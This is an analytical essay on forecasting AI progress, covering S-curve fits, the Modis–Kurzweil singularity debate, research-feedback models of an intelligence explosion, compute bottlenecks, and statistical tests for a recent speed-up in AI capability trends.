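With enough measurements the noise would average out, but only someone who knew that the curve was logistic could work out the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that many S-curves are not logistic. Logistic growth slows from the beginning, while other processes grow freely until they run into whatever limits them. Suppose the growth rate stays constant up to half the ceiling and then falls steadily to zero. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical up to a level of 50, so no one could tell them apart below that level, even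 with perfect data.

We should expect curves like this for ordinary reasons. Early adopters of a technology are usually enthusiasts, and their behaviour may reveal nothing about how many other people will want it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each with a small group that caught the disease first and a large group with different immunity. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely.

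### How far off a fitted ceiling can be

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used about 35,000 simulated fits to measure the error in estimating an S-curve's ceiling. They generated points from logistic curves with known ceilings, added noise, and fitted new curves to the result. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%, and he quotes an error of up to 75% for a curve at 23% of its ceiling.

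These figures describe the best case, because the simulated data really did come from logistic curves. Modis's own work on world population shows how much else can go wrong. A logistic curve fitted to the twentieth century gave him a ceiling of about 9 billion people, and one fitted to the whole period since the time of Christ gave 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. (He places the second curve at 23% of its ceiling, but the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.)

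The errors also tend to be underestimates. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and that estimates of the midpoint, where absolute growth starts to slow, drift towards the present. In one simulated epidemic, successive forecasts placed the turning point in the near future until it occurred around day 20. They recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance from the start.

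Real forecasts have failed in the same way. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) estimated that the American epidemic would end at about 1.76 million cases and be 90% complete by May 30. By the end of 2020, the country had reported about 20 million cases. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970, but he also forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising.

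### Modis's case against the singularity

Modis nevertheless thinks S-curves rule out the singularity that Kurzweil describes. Anything that multiplies does so in a limited niche, so its growth depends on how much of it exists and how much room is left. Every natural exponential is therefore the first part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will level off eventually but expects this to happen long after the singularity.

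To show that it will happen sooner, Modis estimated how much growth remains after Kurzweil's "knee". An exponential has no knee, so he took the word to mean the point at which growth starts to affect society seriously. He argued that this point can't come much later than 13% of the ceiling, where the exponential is already 15% above the S-curve. He also argued that a process below about 10% of its final size is too small to have a serious effect, like a seedling that a rabbit can still eat.

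He then placed the knee at 7% of the ceiling for American oil production, 8% for world population and 12.5% for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That leaves at most a 14-fold increase after the knee, and Modis thinks growth of that size in any of Kurzweil's trends would be nothing to worry about. An earlier version, *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), put the knee anywhere from 3% to 28% and allowed up to a hundredfold increase.

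The general rule is sound, since nothing grows forever, but the estimate of tenfold growth is weak. Modis chose the knees by judgement. For world population he considered placing the knee at either 1950, at 28% of the ceiling, or the mid-seventeenth century, at 8%. For Moore's law he assumed the ceiling in advance, so that case is no evidence of where ceilings lie. A process can also matter a lot long before it reaches 10% of its final size. For example, a disease that eventually infects everyone has infected 80 million people when it reaches 1%.

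Modis also set the ceiling far too low in his forecast for the internet. He expected the share of people online to level off at 72% in the United States, and to rise from 18% to only 33% over ten years outside the United States and the European Union. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world's population and more than 90% of Americans were online.

### Stacked S-curves and Moore's law

A common reply to Modis is that a new S-curve can start as the old one levels off. Kurzweil said this about successive methods of computing, and *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves from different innovations.

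Suppose each new method brings a tenfold improvement over nine years. The long-run trend is then exponential growth of about 29% a year, even though each method follows an S-curve. If each method instead takes two-thirds as long as the last, the first takes nine years, the second six and the third four. Infinitely many tenfold improvements then fit into 27 years, which gives a finite-time singularity. If each method takes longer than the last, growth slows down. S-curves can therefore add up to almost any long-run path, so knowing that each one levels off isn't enough to predict the overall trend.

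The history of computer chips looks like a stack of S-curves. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found six waves of growth in the number of transistors Intel fitted into a given area between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. Anyone who fitted an S-curve during one of the first five pauses could have got an excellent fit and wrongly concluded that the growth was over.

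But five successful restarts don't guarantee another. The stacked model doesn't predict how long the flat parts last, and AI research had lulls from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Each new wave may also be more expensive than the last. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, so it rises roughly a thousandfold in forty.

Modis replies that a stack of S-curves has its own S-shaped envelope. In his model, the individual waves get longer until the envelope reaches its midpoint, then get shorter. If a computer company's product names now change three times as often as they used to, Modis would infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted, while Kurzweil would see a sign of acceleration. One way to decide between them is to measure how much each wave adds. Near the ceiling of Modis's envelope, the waves become smaller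 as well as shorter, whereas in an accelerating stack each wave multiplies the level by at least as much as the one before.

We can test this with a forecast Modis made about Moore's law. In 2012 he predicted that the number of transistors per processor would rise at most eightfold before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. His latest data point was Poulson, an Intel processor with 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. The comparison is rough because Apple's chip includes a large graphics processor and Modis counted only Intel's products, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

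The count doubled about every 2.2 years between the two chips, a little slower than Moore's law predicts. Modis was right to expect some slowing, but he set the ceiling too low. Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end early, before 2020, and Gordon Moore had suggested around 2015.

### A forecast that AI would develop fastest in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a stack of S-curves to AI itself. Their main dataset is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They describe it as the sum of three logistic waves:

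| Wave | Systems added by the end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | mid-2024 |

The third wave is today's deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. On the fitted curve, it grows fastest in 2024 and is about 97% complete by 2040. Jin and colleagues got a similar date for the fastest growth, late 2024, from the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023. They expect the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a breakthrough in the underlying theory, and conclude that the singularity will not come soon.

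The agreement between the two fits is weaker evidence than it looks. Both datasets end in 2023, and both fits put the midpoint a year or two later. The third wave had produced about 690 systems by then, so the fitted ceiling is 2.4 times that number. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a ratio close to this from a curve fit with no real information about the ceiling.

The margins of error don't reflect this uncertainty. Jin and colleagues calculate them with a formula meant for straight lines, which gives a margin of only a few systems on a forecast of about 1,700 in 2040. If the third wave's ceiling were off by 20%, the forecast would be off by more than 300 systems.

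Their comparison with other curves has a similar problem. The three waves fit the total far better than a single exponential does, but they have ten adjustable constants, compared with two or three for an exponential. The runner-up was a log-periodic power law, a formula with a critical date at which its slope typically becomes infinite. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants and gives better models lower scores, the stacked S-curves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88, a negligible difference. The S-curves had a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but on this criterion the data hardly favour a model with a ceiling over one with a singularity.

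It is too early to check the forecast against new counts. At the end of 2026, the fitted curve still has the third wave adding systems at about 92% of its peak rate, a drop that would be hard to detect. Other measures count against the claim that AI was developing fastest around 2024. The ECI started rising faster in April 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss curve turned in February 2026. These results don't refute the fit, because a count of systems can level off while the systems keep getting better, but they undermine it as a forecast of capability. The exception for theoretical breakthroughs also makes the forecast hard to test, because anyone could call continued progress a fourth wave.

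*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that the midpoint had already passed, whereas METR had found that such fits put it far in the future. The paper also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve separately, and argued that this model implies a slowdown soon.

A logistic curve that has passed its midpoint has less than one doubling left, yet METR's time horizon estimates more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR kept adding models to its chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026. It also found a statistical model that predicts the task results better than METR's method. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* reports that the blogger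 Scott Alexander lists Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, along with repeated underestimates of solar power. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, but their S-curve seems at least as fragile.

### What a ceiling rules out

A ceiling on capability rules out growth that continues forever and any date at which capability becomes infinite. An intelligence explosion could still happen, because progress could speed up sharply and level off only far above human ability. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees that all exponentials eventually flatten, but objects that one can't infer from this whether they will flatten before reaching a dangerous level.

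If the ceiling is above the dangerous level, it may buy very little time. On a logistic curve, the delay in reaching a level D, compared with the exponential that the curve starts out as, is −ln(1 − D/K)/r. When D is half the ceiling, that is exactly one doubling time. For a capability that doubles every six months, the delays would be:

| Dangerous level, as a share of the ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
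| 10% | about 4 weeks |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 90% | about 20 months |

The height of a ceiling matters far more than its existence, because a ceiling below the dangerous level would prevent the danger entirely. Forecasters can't determine that height from early data, but they sometimes can if they know what causes the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post that preceded the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, gives the example of a disease, which can't infect more people than there are. If each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, cases start to fall once two-thirds of the population is immune.

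Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, so human ability doesn't set a comparable limit for AI. Any limit on an intelligence explosion would have to come from a shortage of something AI research needs, such as computing power or time for experiments.

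## Predicting the bend from a model of AI research

A curve fitted to past progress can't show the effect of something that has mostly not happened yet, such as AI taking over AI research. The alternative is to model how research produces progress and then work out when growth should speed up.

In Kendiukhov's very simple model of this kind, AI's level grows exponentially while people design it. Once AI is better than its designers, it replaces them. Its growth rate then becomes proportional to its own level, so its growth is hyperbolic. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and assumes that humans start 100 times ahead. AI then catches up in about ten years and reaches infinity about two years later. If humans start 1,000 times ahead, the process takes only five years longer.

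This model gives a date for the elbow, but data from before the elbow can't confirm the model's prediction for the period after it. The designers' intelligence was constant throughout the earlier period, so any rule linking intelligence to the growth rate would fit the data equally well. Some of those rules produce no singularity. Choosing between them requires evidence about how research effort turns into progress.

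### The research feedback equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, a given level of performance needs half as much computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity, and the exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises output by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

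The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so if β is 1 and labour stays constant, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

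Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth rate = cA^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising and efficiency follows a hyperbola. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows down.

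Researchers usually express this condition with the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires r to be above 1. Good's claim that better machines would unquestionably lead to an explosion therefore assumes that r is above 1, which he had no way to measure.

The equation is about efficiency, but Good was writing about intelligence, and even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would not achieve much. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) account for intelligence by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives efficiency and capability separate returns and uses them to derive a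 "binding" return that has to exceed 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That seems right as long as the model is accurate about efficiency.

### How the date depends on r

If efficiency grows at a rate g when AI takes over, the singularity comes after 1/(β(r − 1)g). Chan and colleagues take an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, which makes g about 15% a month. Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Keeping β and g the same and changing r gives these dates:

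| r | Time from full automation to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | never |
| 1.00 | never |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.10 | 64 months |
| 1.20 | 32 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 2.09 | 6 months |

The lowest and highest values of r in the table are the ends of a published 90% interval for one field of AI research. The estimate for that field is therefore compatible with both a singularity six months after full automation and no singularity at all. Even at r = 0.73, software efficiency would rise about 100-fold in five years, compared with 10,000-fold at a constant growth rate. By then, efficiency would take 16 months to double.

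Chan and colleagues also estimate 17 months, but for a tenfold rise in the growth rate. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, and infinitely many take 19. In the table, 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate at the start, so the first doubling takes slightly under four months and the growth rate is ten times higher after 15. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* works out both versions of the singularity date.

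The date depends on other uncertain numbers too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72 and the singularity comes 23 months after full automation. The growth rate of efficiency matters just as much. Published estimates range from threefold a year, which would put the singularity at 28 months, to tenfold, which would put it at 13.

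### How researchers estimate r

The interval from 0.73 to 2.09 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, as a stand-in for research effort. They compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast each field's software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include 1.

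Counting papers misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. If the wider research community grew more slowly than the count suggests, the true r is higher. Growth in computing power biases the estimate in the other direction, because some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from their larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

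Their second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put the continuous growth rates at about 1.1 a year for efficiency (a threefold annual improvement), 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power, r is about 0.96. If efficiency instead doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, r is 1.6. Whether r is above or below the threshold therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is used.

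*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier estimates, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, that progress would slow down with a fixed human workforce. An explosion therefore depends on how much research effort AI adds.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this instead of assuming full automation. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency responds to research effort, how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much capability responds to efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself. They put the first quantity at 1. For the third, they find that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the ECI. To reach the threshold, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Their rough estimate for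 the period since coding agents launched is 9% per point, which would raise productivity about 1.9-fold over seven points, short of the tripling required.

By this estimate, the loop has a strength of about 0.6 and is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point has been rising. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets, so I put more weight on the method than on the current estimate.

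### Why partial automation makes the elbow gradual

The dates in the table start on the day when AI does all the research, but AI is taking over the work task by task. Suppose AI does a share s of it and a fixed number of people do the rest. In a common formula for combining two inputs, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, doubling efficiency then multiplies effective labour by 2^s instead of 2. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, the growth rate changes as follows each time efficiency doubles:

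| Share of research done by AI | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | −50% |
| 25% | −37% |
| 50% | −19% |
| 75% | +3% |
| 100% | +31% |

The threshold is a share of 1/r, or 72%. As AI approaches and passes it, the downward pressure on growth gradually fades, disappears and turns into a weak upward pressure, which gets stronger as people hand over more work. (In practice companies also hire more people, which has helped to keep growth steady so far.) The model then predicts a long, gentle curve around the day of full automation instead of a sudden bend on that day. This makes the bend harder to date, but as Kendiukhov notes, a gradual transition would let people observe some of the new growth pattern before AI surpasses its designers.

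The AI Futures Model, a simulation by Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, has a gradual transition of this kind. It treats coding and research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) as separate skills that AI acquires at different times. This is more realistic than a single switch, but it requires more numbers that nobody has measured well.

Partial automation can also produce a temporary bend. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, even infinite progress on that one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other algorithm too. They call this a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

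AI might become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including improving algorithms, without becoming much better at the rest of the work in the economy. The research loop could then accelerate while broader capabilities did not.

### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that supporters of an intelligence explosion assume sustained, accelerating growth without enough evidence. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more work. In the case of Moore's law, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

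The same figures also show why diminishing returns do not settle the question. Over those four decades chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes r roughly 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated enormously even though the ideas were getting harder to find. (This overstates the r for labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues measured research spending, which also pays for equipment.)

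Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess. This argument is weaker, since whether progress at chess looks linear varies with the scale used to measure it. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done.

Thorstad is right that a feedback loop alone does not imply an explosion. But his argument rules one out only if r is below 1, and the estimates for AI software are too uncertain to show that.

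A related problem is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten. Suppose they joined a human staff of 2,000. With λ at 1.40, the equation absurdly implies that research would immediately become about 400,000 times faster.

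Jones's equation was meant for economies where the inputs grow by a few percent a year. Its failure at such extremes means that an r estimated from slow growth may not apply to a sudden, large increase in AI labour, but it doesn't show that the feedback is weak.

### The shortage of computing power

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the supply of chips would hardly grow during an explosion driven by software alone. Ho and Whitfill treat experiments and labour as the two inputs to a Cobb-Douglas formula, with a weight of two-thirds on computing power. If only labour grows, the effective r is a third of the original. Their central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models is still above 1.

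The shortage of computing power could even prevent an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that this depends on whether labour can replace computing power. If the two are good substitutes, an explosion is possible. If they are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a fixed stock of chips caps research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves, and in that case human researchers could have caused one by themselves.

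Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates the height of such a ceiling. Its formula has a substitution parameter, ρ, which is negative when the two inputs, labour and computing power, are complements. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The table compares the Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no ceiling, with a version of Davidson's formula that gives the two inputs equal weight.

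| Labour multiplied by | Research output with a ceiling | Research output without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 6.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10.4 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 24 times | 100 times |
| unlimited | 32 times | unlimited |

Over the first thousandfold increase in labour, the formula with a ceiling gives slightly more output than the one without. So even good data from that range might not reveal whether there is a ceiling.

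A 32-fold speed-up would be brief. If unlimited AI labour arrived all at once, with the number of chips fixed and β at 1.01, software would go through five doublings in about six months instead of 22. By then ideas would be so much harder to find that the growth rate would have fallen back to its original level, and it would keep falling.

The evidence on which case applies is poor. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to measure how easily labour replaces computing power. The two came out as substitutes in one version of the analysis and as strong complements in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms alone don't remove the computing bottleneck in the second version, because they reduce the computing power a given experiment needs but make the frontier models more advanced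 at the same rate.

One reply is that researchers can often learn from small experiments and extrapolate to large models. Another is that computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and neither computing power nor the number of researchers became a hard limit. This history is decent evidence against a low ceiling on research in general, but weaker evidence if progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models.

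*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) supports the more pessimistic view. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from language models one at a time, and compared how different designs perform as they get larger. They found that the benefits of better algorithms may depend on growing computing power, in which case part of what looks like software progress would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues report the paper's estimates as gains of about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

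Compute might keep growing, because AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback loop to their model and find that it makes acceleration easier, though it is slower than the software loop.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Every version of the equation so far raises A to some power. In equations of this kind, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation.

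Write the speed of improvement as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity, and if it is infinite, there is none. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

If f(A) = A·log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Each of these steps squares A, and reaching infinity would take infinitely many steps of equal length, so A grows double exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time. If f(A) = A·log(A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite and there is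 a singularity.

Ord gives a plausible way to get the first of these formulas, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Kurzweil preferred the same formula, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord admits that this zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that diminishing returns could easily push growth out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

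### Why generation time matters

A new AI system can't help design its successor until it exists. Generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helps design. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as though each gain started to help immediately.

Suppose a generation takes one month, A starts at 1, and each generation adds A². The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one month. With separate generations, A is 2 after one month, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following months, and it passes three million in the fifth. A is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

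The same is true however much each generation adds. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Halving them every time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, is quick enough, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on has no limit. Even multiplying A by a billion every time doesn't produce a singularity unless generation times shrink fast enough, and if they do, adding 1 every time is sufficient.

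The length of training runs is a serious problem for the 17-month forecast. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the third doubling of efficiency would take less than three months, and the ninth would take about 16 days. A large training run can currently take three months or more. To keep pace with the forecast, a company would have to get several doublings from each run or improve its models without training new ones from scratch.

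*The Singularity Has a Distribution* works out what happens if a fixed delay separates each gain in efficiency from its effect on research. There is no singularity, even when r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r during each delay, which is double exponential growth. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every six months. (The paper also lets ideas arrive at random times, which spreads out the date of the singularity in models that have one.)

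Generation times could become much shorter. In some loops, an AI agent can already rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better pretraining method takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, but did not suggest that this could continue forever.

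### Ord's four phases

If generation time falls to some minimum and each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases:

1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster pace.
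4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

On a logarithmic chart, this is a straight line that curves upward into a steeper straight line and then flattens out. The upward curve, or elbow, takes up the entire second phase.

Suppose each generation improves capability by 20%. The first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Generation time reaches the minimum after 50 months, when capability has risen 22-fold. Anyone extrapolating from those 50 months would predict a singularity in month 60, but capability would rise only another sixfold by then and keep growing exponentially at a steady rate. The forecast would be wrong about the singularity but right that progress had become far faster, since capability would have gone from growing 44% a year to multiplying almost ninefold a year.

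### What measured returns can and cannot settle

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but researchers can measure f(A) only over the range that AI has already covered. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. Returns could be above 1 today and fall later because of a chip shortage, or be below 1 today and rise as AI takes over more of the research.

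Rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would never reach a singularity. Measurement error makes prediction harder still, because a small change in returns near the threshold leads to a completely different long-run outcome.

Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests tracking how returns are changing, and how far and how fast generation time can fall. He would consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

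I think Ord's conclusion is right about singularities but too pessimistic about intelligence explosions in the ordinary sense, which don't need infinite growth. As he says himself, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. In Chan and colleagues' model, the growth rate rises tenfold once efficiency has doubled about 8.5 times, or improved roughly 360-fold. So r only has to stay at 1.39 over that range and could fall below 1 afterwards.

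A range that wide has a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But the supply of chips grew quickly throughout those years, so we can't tell from this record whether returns would hold up over the same range without more chips.

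## Testing recent AI data for a change of trend

Models of AI research don't settle whether progress will accelerate, but you can test whether it already has without knowing the cause. You fit both a straight line and a bent line to the scores, then check whether the bent line's fit is better by more than chance would explain.

### One line or two

When Epoch AI dated a break to April 2024, it started with ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the 17 that had set a new record when they came out. A straight line through these points has two constants, a starting level and a slope. Adding a bend requires two more, a second slope and a date for the bend.

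The bent line can never fit worse, since its two slopes could always be equal. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) makes the comparison fairer by adding a penalty for each constant:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of constants, and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line. A lower BIC is better. With 17 points, two extra constants add about 5.7 to the BIC, so a bend has to reduce RSS by at least 28% to lower the BIC overall.

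Epoch's best bend, on April 8, 2024, reduced them by about 42%. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. That difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the odds of a bend should be multiplied by 5.7. Someone who initially considered a bend and a straight line equally likely should now give the bend a probability of 85%. Someone who started at 4 to 1 against a bend should end at 59%. On this calculation, the evidence for a bend is moderate.

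### Searching for the date

The calculation also somewhat favors the bent line, because it counts the date of the bend as one ordinary constant even though Epoch tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that fitted best. Even if progress is steady, random variation will make the scores seem to bend somewhere, and a search over that many dates will find the place. If the date counted as three constants instead of one, the bent line's BIC would be 52.7, which is worse than the straight line's.

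How much speed-up METR's time horizons show depends on where the record is split. The horizon doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-2 (November 2019) and GPT-4 (March 2023), and every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so splitting the record at GPT-4 shows almost no speed-up. But splitting it at o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, gives doubling times of 6.4 months before and 3.9 months after, a speed-up of 64%.

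Those figures use only the first and last models in each period. A proper fit uses all the models, but the results still vary. METR found that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 75%, while Epoch found a 40% speed-up in October of that year.

To see how much its result depended on particular models, Epoch drew 2,000 new samples from its data and repeated the analysis on each. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it had a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the date of the break was March 2023 to August 2024.

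A re-analysis of METR's data, posted on an online forum, used a similar check, repeating the fit thousands of times and leaving out a random 20% of the record-setting models each time. The bent line usually still fitted better than the straight one. The median estimate for the date of the bend was late April 2024, about six months before Epoch's date for the same measure. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

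These checks show that the bend doesn't depend on one or two unusual models. They are less useful for ruling out chance, because every sample reuses the same scores, including any bend that appeared in them by accident.

### Simulated accelerations

Running the test on artificial data, where the right answer is known, can show how often chance produces a bend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then grew two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of the simulated benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimated its capability from those scores alone. They then fitted a bent line without using the true date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio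 of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, a doubling of the slope was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models accelerated, but the size of the acceleration hardly affected detection time.

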